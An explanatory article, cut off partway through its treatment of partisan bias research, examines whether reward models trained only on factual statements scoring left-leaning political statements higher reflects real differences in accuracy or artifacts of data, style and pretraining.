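# Does ideological asymmetry in factual accuracy justify politically skewed truthfulness rewards?

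## Truthfulness rewards, political skew and the question between them

A truthfulness reward is a numerical score that should be high for true statements and low for false ones. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use this score in training to push a model towards accurate answers. The score usually comes from a second model, called a reward model, that takes text as input.

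The political question arose from a result that surprised Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024). In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and most of those models then scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. One could read this as a fault in the training, or as the right outcome, on the grounds that a reward for truth ought to disfavour the American right if it makes more factual errors than the left. Choosing between these readings takes evidence about people, datasets and models, and some care with the words "bias" and "accuracy", which each cover several different things.

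Left and right refer roughly to the Democratic and Republican sides in the United States, except where another country is discussed. Each side's positions change over time. Republicans championed free trade for decades, then turned to tariffs under Donald Trump. Fulay and colleagues note that a seemingly factual issue can become politicised, as climate change did, and that a political one can stop being controversial. Any finding about which side errs more is therefore specific to a country and period.

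### From pairs of answers to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

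The reward model itself starts out as a language model. Developers attach a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. The usual training rule, which goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of preference, converts two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Here each r is the score of one answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which makes the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty is about 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Because only the gap between scores affects these values, adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score on its own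 is not a probability that a statement is true.

Ordinarily, the chosen answer is the one that somebody preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgements under time pressure and with their own cultural assumptions, and that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. With a truthfulness reward, the true answer counts as chosen and the false one as rejected, regardless of which one people prefer. For example, Fulay and colleagues used a pair in which the true statement is that the ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation and the false one is that it protects the earth from pollution. A truthfulness dataset is a collection of such statements, each marked true or false.

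The formula contains no term for truth, so any feature of the text that helps separate chosen from rejected answers will lower the penalty, whether that feature is accuracy or a phrase that happens to be more common in the false answers. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth and falsehood. A trained reward model also returns a score for any text, including sentences about abortion or taxation that resemble nothing in its training pairs.

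How much a difference in scores matters depends on the last step. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this step approximates:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. It equals the probability before this training, multiplied by an exponential of the reward, with Z rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The number β sets how much the reward can change the model's answers, and a modest difference in scores can become a large difference in what users read. Suppose a model was equally likely to give either of two answers about paid family leave, and one of them scores half a point higher. After training, the split is about 62–38 with β at 1 and about 88–12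 with β at 4.

### Skew and bias

Political skew here means a systematic difference between the scores a reward model gives to left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The simplest measure is the average score of the left-leaning statements minus the average score of the right-leaning ones. A skew may or may not be justified, and "bias" refers only to an unjustified skew, one that departs from a proper standard.

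Not all philosophers divide the vocabulary this way. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral, "functional" notion of bias as whatever guides a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Johnson counts the human visual system's assumption that light comes from above as a useful bias. Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, ties the concept to systematic departures from a norm or standard of correctness, but also allows the word a non-pejorative sense, as when a coin is biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this second sense. Using "skew" for the measurement and "bias" for the criticism does not require settling this disagreement.

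Unequal treatment alone does not establish bias. A review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a judge who convicts defendants when the evidence of guilt is overwhelming and acquits them when it is not. Nobody would call that judge biased against the people convicted. Avoiding bias requires treating relevantly similar cases similarly, and for a truthfulness reward the relevant similarity is how well the evidence supports a statement. Two well-supported claims should therefore score about the same even if they please different parties, and both should score higher than a debunked claim.

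The same reviewer imagines a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often, and argues, against Kelly, that this referee is incompetent but not biased. A reward model could likewise be poor at recognising truth without favouring either party. Conversely, if one side's statements in a test were more accurate and the reward model scored both sides equally, the skew would be zero but the model would be biased against the more accurate side.

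### Factual claims and policy statements

This standard works only for statements that evidence could show to be true or false. The claim that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid together take the largest share of the US federal budget is factual, and anyone can check it against the accounts. "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents", one of the left-leaning sentences that Fulay and colleagues used, is a policy statement that rests on values as well as facts. Its right-leaning counterpart, which would leave the decision to employers, also rests on both.

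People often confuse the two kinds. *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims* describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 44% of respondents labelled the budget claim an opinion, while 29% labelled "Democracy is the greatest form of government" a factual statement. Party loyalty affected which mistakes people made. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to treat as factual the view that a $15-an-hour federal minimum wage is essential for the economy's health, while Republicans were more likely to do so with "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient".

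Much political speech mixes factual claims with value judgements. In the sentence "a higher minimum wage will help poor families, so we should raise it", the first half is a prediction. Economists can test it by comparing poor households' incomes in places that did and did not raise the wage, and by counting any jobs or hours lost. The second half also assumes that the gain to those families outweighs any losses to employers, customers or workers whose hours are cut. Someone can therefore accept the prediction but reject the policy, or support the policy for other reasons while doubting the prediction. If the prediction is false, that is a good reason for a truthfulness reward to mark the sentence down, but there is no comparable reason to penalise the recommendation. Some philosophers hold that value judgements can be true or false, but even on their view a model could not learn which ones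 are true from a dataset of facts about the ozone layer.

The mixture also complicates comparisons between left and right. In one pair from the MIT test, the right-leaning statement is that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "discourages work", which is an empirical claim that could be false. The left-leaning statement is that the same policy is necessary to address income inequality, which combines a claim about causes with a goal. A gap between their scores might reflect the evidence on work incentives, a preference for the goal, or neither.

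### Four meanings of "less accurate"

Saying that one side is less accurate than the other can mean at least four things, which researchers measure separately. Partisan bias is the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's own side. Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. The third is the number of false beliefs a person holds. The fourth, misinformation sharing, is passing on false or misleading content, whether or not one believes it.

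Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) stresses in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* that the first two are distinct, because someone may be very good at telling true news from false and still find stories that suit their politics far more believable. To illustrate how all four can differ, the table gives the share of political claims that an invented voter, Dana, believes.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
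| Claims that favour Dana's party | 90% | 30% |
| Claims that favour the other party | 70% | 10% |

Averaging each column gives 80% belief in true claims and 20% in false ones, so Dana has good truth discernment, at 60 points. Averaging each row gives 60% belief in congenial claims and 40% in uncongenial ones, so Dana also has a partisan bias of 20 points.

The number of falsehoods Dana believes depends on which ones circulate. Out of 100 false claims split evenly between the parties, Dana believes 20. If 90 of the 100 favour Dana's party, Dana believes 28, and if only 10 do, Dana believes 12, although Dana's judgement is the same in each case. Kelly Garrett, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, described a real situation like this in Ohio State News' *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021). Garrett said that liberals and conservatives both make errors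 that suit their own side, but that conservatives make mistakes more often because far more of the misinformation in circulation supports their positions.

Now suppose Dana loses interest in politics and believes a random half of all claims. Partisan bias and discernment both drop to zero, but the number of false claims Dana believes rises sharply, to 50 in 100. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason people believe many false claims, which is a low acceptance threshold. A person with a low threshold tends to believe whatever they encounter, true or false.

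Sharing is an even weaker guide to what people believe. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, review experiments in which some people judged whether headlines were accurate and others said whether they would share them. Truth predicted the accuracy judgements much better than partisan fit did, but partisan fit was the better predictor of what people said they would share. Dana might therefore share a politically congenial headline that a moment's thought would have shown to be false. Dana could also believe 28 falsehoods and share none for lack of a social media account.

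All four measures describe people, but a reward model scores statements. Evidence about Democrats and Republicans is therefore relevant to a skew in those scores only if we can infer which statements are false from who makes errors.

### Three explanations

Training for truthfulness might raise the scores of left-leaning statements. One explanation is that the right makes or spreads more false claims, and the reward reflects that difference. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, defends an especially strong version of this view, that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The examples for honesty are denial of climate change and of vaccine efficacy, which Hagendorff describes as more prevalent on the far right. The argument is strong for claims like those, since a truthful model has to reject them whoever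 is offended. It does not apply to whether family leave should be compulsory, which no scientific consensus could decide. Much of Hagendorff's case also depends on harmlessness, which a reward for truth alone does not cover.

Another possible cause is claim selection, meaning the choice of which claims enter a dataset, which can produce a skew even when every label is correct. If a dataset's false statements include dozens of myths about vaccines and global warming but no exaggerated stories about the dangers of nuclear power, a model could learn from it that false statements tend to sound right-wing. Label bias is a separate fault, a systematic error in the labels, as when labellers mark contested claims false more readily if they dislike the conclusion. Claim selection also affects research on people. Clemm von Hohenberg showed that a difference in discernment between Democrats and Republicans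 can appear or vanish with the choice of headlines. Lopsided political content is a less plausible explanation, though, when a dataset contains hardly any politics.

The skew might instead come from associations that the model learned before truthfulness training began. The best reason to take this seriously comes from Christian and colleagues, who report on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". When the team trained its own reward models under identical conditions, the difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Hagendorff, by contrast, holds that political leanings seem to enter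 mainly in the later stages of training. The Gemma and Llama results make the stages hard to separate, because a reward model carries values from the earlier stage into the later one. However, these results concern personal achievement and human connection, neither of which is specific to a political party, and Christian and colleagues did not test for a left–right difference.

These explanations can all be true at once. A model may have learned an association because one side really did publish more falsehoods, and a dataset may exaggerate a real difference. Only a real asymmetry could justify the skew, and even then only for statements that are themselves false or poorly supported. A truthfulness reward should still score a true statement from the more error-prone side as true.

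## Reward models trained on facts that favour left-leaning statements

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to be helpful, harmless and truthful at once, so if the model ends up leaning left, it is hard to tell which aim caused it. Fulay and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of truthfulness. They first tested three publicly available reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, that had been trained on people's preferences between answers. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Since that could reflect the opinions of the people who chose the answers, the team then trained its own reward models only on true and false statements.

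### The truthfulness experiment

The new reward models started from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published its training text. The team used versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nobody had fine-tuned these versions to chat or to please users.

The researchers trained each version on one of four truthfulness datasets. SciQ covers school science, and FEVER consists of statements drawn from Wikipedia about people, films and other subjects. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. For the fourth, the researchers had the language models GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods, such as "orangutans are great apes" and "saturn is the fourth planet from the sun". The researchers read several hundred of these and judged 90–95% to be objectively true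 or false.

The team trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets. It trained each of the twelve combinations five times, using a different random 80% of the data each time, for a total of 60 models.

To test the reward models, Fulay and colleagues built TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write the pairs in batches of 50, with instructions to match a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic and keep the two similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Police reform is necessary to address systemic racism and excessive use of force", and the right-leaning one calls for giving law enforcement more support and power. The team scored every statement with the reward models and compared the average scores for the two sides.

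Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The combinations are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than getting at least 11 heads in 12 fair coin tosses, which would happen about 0.3% of the time. All three Pythia models were trained on the same text and all twelve combinations used the same test sentences, so one association in that text or one quirk in those sentences could tilt every result. The five repeats show only that the outcome does not depend on which facts were assigned to the training portion.

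As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication on current models, so the finding is still based on language models from 2023 that are tiny by present standards.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) complicates the result for reward models trained on human preferences. It compared seven such models, which seem to include two of the three that Fulay and colleagues tested, with American survey answers. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages, then measured how far these were from the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education, a group not usually thought of as left-wing.

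The two results can both be right. Elle's questions covered science and personal relationships as well as politics, and the measure is higher when the model's answers are spread like the group's. A reward model that scores the options almost equally will therefore resemble a group whose members disagree, even if it slightly favours the more left-leaning of two slogans.

### Reading the results by topic

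To see which issues drove the skew, Fulay and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the scores. In simplified form it was:

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{model}} + c_{\text{topic}} + (b + d_{\text{topic}})\times \text{right}$$

Here "right" equals 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The terms a and c account for reward models that give everything a high score and for topics on which both sides score well. The sum b + d is the average score of the right-leaning statements on a topic minus that of the left-leaning ones. The main effect, b, is the same for every topic, and the interaction, d, is how much a particular topic departs from it. A negative sum means left-leaning statements scored higher.

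The main effect for the reward models trained on truth was −0.050. For nine of the fifteen topics, the table shows the sum of this effect and the topic's interaction term.

| Topic | Interaction | Total lean | Higher-scoring side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 | Left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 | Left |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 | Left |
| Immigration | −0.051 | −0.101 | Left |
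| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 | Left |
| Minimum wage | +0.036 | −0.014 | Left |
| Healthcare | +0.067 | +0.017 | Right |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 | Right |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 | Right |

The interaction alone can mislead. For the minimum wage it is positive, which looks like a lean to the right, but the total is slightly to the left. The significance tests in the published table also apply to the interactions rather than the totals. The interaction for climate change has a standard error of 0.022, larger than the estimate itself, so the regression cannot distinguish the lean on climate from the main effect. Climate may still show a lean, since the main effect is to the left. The totals for healthcare and the minimum wage are so close to zero that they are weak evidence of a lean in either direction.

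These gaps are modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.232 gives the left-leaning statement on labour unions a 56% chance of being preferred to its right-leaning counterpart, and the main effect alone gives 51%. Later training with β = 4 would shift two equally likely statements about unions to a split of about 72–28 in favour of the left-leaning one. These figures are averages over all twelve combinations, so the gap in the largest models was probably wider.

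The main effect in the regression for the three preference-trained reward models was −0.516, but this doesn't make them ten times as skewed as the models trained on truth, because each reward model has its own scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would multiply its gap by ten without changing the order of any pair. Only the direction and rank of each topic's lean are comparable. Among the preference-trained models, taxation was the only one of the fifteen topics that leaned right, and climate change leaned left most strongly. With training on truth, five topics leaned right, including the death penalty, and climate change had only the sixth-strongest lean to the left.

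That ranking fits poorly with the simplest version of the partisan-error explanation, in which the scores follow the amount of false material on each side. Climate should then rank near the top, since denial of climate change was one of Hagendorff's two examples of error on the far right. Labour unions should rank well below it, because that dispute is largely about interests and economic trade-offs. The argument is only suggestive, because most TwinViews statements recommend policies, and whether policy recommendations can be scored for truth at all is a separate problem.

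### Political content and writing style

The most obvious possible cause of the left-leaning skew was political content in the training data. To check for it, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest keywords for a standard list of political topics, searched all four datasets for them and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets had some political content. SciQ had 35 examples about the environment, one of which asks what is primarily to blame for recent global warming and gives "human actions" as the answer. Only a few of the flagged items had any possible partisan slant. The team removed the political items before training the reward models, but the models still favoured left-leaning statements.

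Because a keyword search can miss political content that its keywords don't cover, the researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check 1,000 examples from each dataset, and it also found very little. Some political material may still have been missed, especially because the researchers used a Western, mainly American idea of what counts as political. But a few stray items seem unlikely to tilt four such different datasets in the same direction.

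The other possible cause was style, since false statements in a dataset may differ from true ones in wording as well as accuracy. Fulay and colleagues print ten false statements from FEVER, and six contain "only", "incapable" or "refused", such as the claim that the sprinter Usain Bolt is "incapable of competing in sports". None of the ten true statements contains any of these words. A reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing "only", and then penalise the TwinViews sentence "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman" for its wording rather than its view of marriage or its accuracy.

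To test whether wording caused the political skew, the team trained a much simpler n-gram model on each dataset. This model uses only counts of words and sequences of up to three words, so wording would be the likely cause if it showed the same skew as the Pythia models. It showed the same skew on the 4,000 generated facts and falsehoods, and the team accepts that style is probably the best explanation there. Its skew on the other three datasets, including FEVER, was not clearly related to that of the Pythia models.

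So style may explain the left lean in a quarter of the combinations, and short phrases do not seem to explain it in the rest. The test uses a word counter, which cannot detect subtler features that a large neural network can, such as a confident tone or the even tone of an encyclopedia.

The test sentences are also a weak point, because some TwinViews pairs match a left-leaning statement about a benefit with a right-leaning complaint. In one example, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy "will create jobs", and the right-leaning one is that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A reward model that gives higher scores to a constructive tone would appear to favour the left in such pairs.

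The researchers checked whether the statements had the intended politics. Two of them read random samples, and Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rated every statement. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements evidently sounded left-leaning. One made a conservative case for parents' freedom to choose early childhood education in language more typical of the left. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and the language model that wrote the pairs may have introduced biases. Repeating the test with sentences written by committed people on each side would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

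### What the models already associate with truth

Almost no political claims were left in the training data, so the first two explanations cannot account for the skew directly. The reward models were not trained on the right's false claims marked false, and nobody could have produced the skew by choosing too many right-wing myths for these datasets or labelling them unfairly. If partisan error or partisan claim selection matters here, it has to work through something that Pythia had already learned about politics and truth.

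The text Pythia learned from could produce this skew. Suppose it contains thousands of articles debunking claims of election fraud, so the model represents the vocabulary of those claims much as it represents other things people call false. Training on facts about the ozone layer and the length of the Danube would then teach the reward model to give low scores to anything represented that way. A right-leaning sentence about voter identification might lose a few points because it shares some of that vocabulary, even if it is accurate or recommends a policy rather than asserting a fact. The skew would originate in real errors but also penalise statements that contain none.

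*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, raises the possibility that models link the notion of truth with certain political leanings and that fine-tuning on fairly impartial data strengthens the link. Fulay's team planned to look for this link by comparing how the models represent political statements and statements from the truthfulness datasets. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not work on the study, similarly suggested in MIT News' *Study: Some Language Reward Models Exhibit Political Bias* that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can bring out unintended biases elsewhere.

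*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on a newer model. It studies the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using probes instead of reward models. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity, here 4,096 numbers for each statement, to estimate the probability that the statement is true.

The researchers deliberately drew their training data from uncontroversial material, a set of 9,192 statements based on Wikipedia articles on subjects such as geography and science, and held back 1,840 of the statements for testing. A language model had first screened out politically or socially controversial articles. Each falsehood was a minimal edit of a true statement. For example, one called *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy instead of a science fiction film. These minimal edits leave much less room for stylistic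 differences between true and false statements than FEVER does.

The probes correctly classified 94–99% of new statements of the same kind. The researchers then applied them to 360 controversial statements on topics such as election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. The probes rated as true most of the statements that liberals tend to endorse. The simplest probe gave these statements a median probability of 86% of being true, and another, built from eight features of the model's activity, gave 68%. A classifier trained only on uncontroversial facts therefore also produced a political pattern in a second model, using a different method.

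Part of that pattern surely reflects accuracy. One of the conservative statements was that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, which is false, so a good truth probe should reject it. Kozlowski and colleagues sorted the statements by who would be expected to endorse them and did not label them true or false, so their figures cannot show which rejections were warranted.

Adding the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican" lowered the median probability for the liberal statements to well below 50% on every probe. Factual accuracy cannot explain this drop, because the statements and probes were the same and only the model's assumed perspective had changed. Accuracy on uncontroversial facts stayed high, apart from a drop from 97% to 88% on one probe.

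On contested questions, then, the probes seem to detect what the model treats as true from its current point of view. A reward model trained on neutral facts might pick up its base model's default point of view in the same way. But Llama had already gone through instruction tuning, so this experiment cannot show which training stage produced the default.

### What comes from pretraining

Before their reward training, the Pythia models had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between the Gemma and Llama families over words like "love" and "freedom" to pretraining, finding it in the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to such words. When they trained reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the families narrowed early and stopped shrinking about a third of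 the way through. Two reward models that another team trained by a different method still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

The truthfulness datasets are far smaller than that. The 4,000 generated statements make about 2,000 pairs. Fulay and colleagues used four-fifths of these for training and went through them once in batches of 128, which updates a reward model's parameters only about a dozen times. Training this brief can teach a model which of its existing features to reward, but it can hardly give the model a new representation of politics.

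A reward model can inherit values without inheriting a lean to the left. Christian and colleagues also measured how reward models ranked words linked to five moral concerns. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so neither family's preferences match one political side.

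*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on politics. The team sampled documents from the training data of three model families and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, about 94% of documents were neutral, 4.46% leaned left and 1.75% leaned right, or 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio in the other three pretraining collections ranged from 1.66 to 2.27. The team checked the classifications against human judgements and found that they missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

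An imbalance in volume could matter if a reward model partly rewards text that sounds familiar. The documents' topics also loosely match the reward models' leanings. Across the datasets, Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents focus on taxation and law enforcement, and left-leaning ones on LGBTQ minorities and renewable energy. The truth-trained reward models leaned right on roughly the first set of issues and left on roughly the second. Gun control is an exception, because the reward models leaned slightly left on it even though gun laws were also a theme of the right-leaning documents.

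Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in each dataset with those that the corresponding model expressed on eight policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, largely because the model gave so many invalid answers. Pythia was also the only model with a slight tendency to support restrictive migration policy, whereas the reward models built on smaller Pythia models favoured left-leaning statements on immigration. This suggests that the skew is not just a copy of the base model's opinions, but Pythia's answers are doubtful evidence because so many were unusable.

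The data offer little support for one possible defence of the skew, that left-leaning text is more common because it is more reliable. The two least curated pretraining collections had the largest imbalances. A collection that developers had filtered for quality had the smallest, at 1.66, slightly below the 1.77 of the broader collection used to train the same model. If reliability caused the imbalance, one would expect careful filtering to increase it. However, quality filters do not check facts, and the difference is small.

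All this evidence is correlational, but *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an intervention. The researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. They had each copy debate simulated users and recorded how often it adopted the user's position. The Wikipedia version did so 13.1 percentage points more often for left-wing users than for right-wing ones. For the Grokipedia version, the difference was −1.2 points, close to even.

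Political text can therefore cause or remove a political lean, at least in how a model responds to people in an argument. The experiment does not show which encyclopedia was more accurate, and it did not use a reward for truth.

### Instruction tuning and other fine-tuning

Much of the literature places the leftward shift later, at instruction tuning, when developers train a model to follow requests. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three open families. They took statements from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and the Political Compass Test. They asked the models about each statement in 30 ways and classified the free-text answers. The base models came out near the political centre, and the tuned versions clearly to the left. The base models' central position is uncertain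 because their answers are erratic. For example, the base version of Llama 2 7B leaned left when asked for its opinion and right when asked to "please respond".

Other methods do find a lean in base models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations for the United States were mostly left-leaning, though generally more mildly so than those of chat models. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3, an open model, already took the same side on the eight policy issues as its later versions. The data used in later training are more lopsided than the pretraining text, with 6.28 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one in the instruction data and 4.46 in the preference data. Later training seems to strengthen an existing lean.

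This debate matters less for the Pythia result, because the Pythia models had no instruction tuning that could have directly caused their skew. Instruction tuning remains a good candidate for the cause of the lean in ordinary chatbots, and human preferences remain one for the lean in preference-trained reward models. Instruction tuning could also have affected the Pythia result through the test sentences. Faulborn and colleagues found a large lean to the left in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is from the same line of models that wrote TwinViews. A model with that lean may have phrased the left's case more attractively.

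In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) doubts that the usual tests measure an underlying lean. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Before the training, the model wrote in partisan voices from both sides. It completed a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", and one about Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, with "a disaster for the American people". After the training, it produced balanced overviews, although its internal activity still contained the direction that separates Democratic from Republican language. Tam argues that tests that force a model to agree or disagree rule out the balanced answer it would otherwise give, and that the lean found in these tests may partly result from their format.

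This objection also applies to TwinViews. Every statement in it is one-sided, and a reward model has to score each one. In actual training, a reward model would score a chatbot's answers, many of which would set out both sides, so the gap in scores between one-sided statements might seldom matter. It would matter more if balanced answers also scored differently depending on which side they presented more favourably, but TwinViews can't be used to test this because it contains no balanced answers.

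Fine-tuning on politically neutral data can also shift a model's political scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, four with political content and four neutral ones for the same kinds of task, such as summarising or answering questions. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on a social and an economic scale. Fine-tuning moved the scores significantly in most cases, and neutral data did so about as often as political data. For Llama 3, the social score shifted on all four neutral datasets and three of the four political ones.

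This makes the Pythia result less strange, since training on non-political text evidently shifts political measurements quite often. The result might reflect a disturbance that almost any further training would cause, rather than a deep link between truth and the left. However, random disturbance should push some reward models left and others right, and 11 of the 12 combinations went left. A shared lean inherited from Pythia's pretraining, or a shared flaw in the test sentences, would explain the agreement better.

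Kamal and colleagues compared political text with non-political text, while the Wikipedia and Grokipedia experiment compared two political sources with different slants. The large effect of training content in the encyclopedia experiment is therefore compatible with Kamal and colleagues' findings, because a mixed collection of political news and posts does not necessarily shift a model left or right.

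### Larger models, larger skew

The skew grew with model size, which is perhaps the most interesting part of the result because larger models generally know more. Fulay and colleagues saw this growth in most of their Pythia comparisons and among the three preference-trained reward models, although those three also differed in their data and training methods.

Studies outside the United States have also found that larger language models lean further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that matches voters with parties. They placed each model on a line from the most left-wing party in the German parliament to the most right-wing. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9% of the way from the centre to the left end, those with 32 billion were 14% of the way, and the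 largest were 22%. Each average covers only two or three models. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern in how models judge the tone of sentences that mention politicians. The larger versions of Qwen and Llama gave more negative ratings for right-wing and far-right politicians than the small versions did, and more positive ratings for those on the left.

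Faulborn and colleagues, however, found that model size made little difference within the Llama and Falcon families once they varied the prompts and allowed free-text answers. They compared a narrower range of sizes, from 7 billion to 40 billion parameters, so they could have missed a trend.

Noise may explain part of the trend. Small models often misread a question or answer inconsistently, and random answers average out near the centre. Communications of the ACM reports that in an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study, the bigger models also gave more consistent answers across German and English. A lean that exists at every size would then look stronger in bigger models because they express it more reliably.

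Fulay and colleagues call the pattern inverse scaling, a term for behaviour that gets worse as models grow, which implies that the skew is a fault. If left-leaning statements in the test were on average better supported by evidence, a more knowledgeable model should favour them more strongly, and the trend would be ordinary improvement. If the skew comes from associations in the training text, a larger model should also show more of it, because it absorbs those associations more thoroughly. Christian and colleagues found such growth on a question with no factually correct answer, what the greatest thing ever is. The difference between Llama and Gemma over the answers "freedom" and "love" generally widened with model size.

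## Partisan bias: whether left and right bend evidence equally

Research going back to work on the "authoritarian personality" in 1950 has linked conservatism to dogmatism, a need for order and discomfort with uncertainty. If those traits made conservatives more likely than liberals to reject unwelcome evidence, false beliefs should be more common on the American right across many subjects.

Asking partisans which side is more biased does little to settle the question. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 American visitors to a psychology website. Democrats rated the average Republican as much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the opposite. Experiments can provide better evidence by keeping the information the same and changing only which side it favours.

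### How a matched-information experiment works

In a classic experiment published in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited strong supporters and strong opponents of capital punishment and showed them invented but realistic studies of whether executions deter murder. Each study came in two versions with identical methods, one showing that capital punishment reduced homicides and the other that it increased them. On average, both camps rated the research as better when its results agreed with their views.

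Suppose such an experiment produced these average ratings out of ten (the numbers are invented):

| | Study finds fewer murders | Study finds more murders |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | 7 | 5 |
| Opponents of the death penalty | 4 | 6 |

Each camp's bias is its rating of the congenial version minus its rating of the uncongenial one. Both camps have a bias of two points. The opponents give lower ratings overall, averaging 5 against the other camp's 6, but the subtraction removes that difference.

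The comparison depends on how well the researchers match the two versions. If the version with fewer murders were slightly better written, and everyone gave it an extra point for that, the supporters' bias would appear to be three points and the opponents' only one. Researchers could then mistake a flaw in the materials for a psychological difference between the groups.

Other experiments change the source instead of the content. Cohen (2003) showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policy, but told some that most congressional Democrats backed it and others that most congressional Republicans did. Members of both parties liked the policy more when told their own party supported it. Turnabout tests on AI models use the same kind of reversal.

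### The results of 51 experiments

Ditto and colleagues gathered 51 experiments of this kind from 38 articles, with 18,815 American participants. They included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, such as a study's methods, a politician's conduct or a proposed policy. They measured the bias in each experiment as a correlation, r, which is zero if people rate congenial and uncongenial information alike and rises towards one as they favour the congenial information more.

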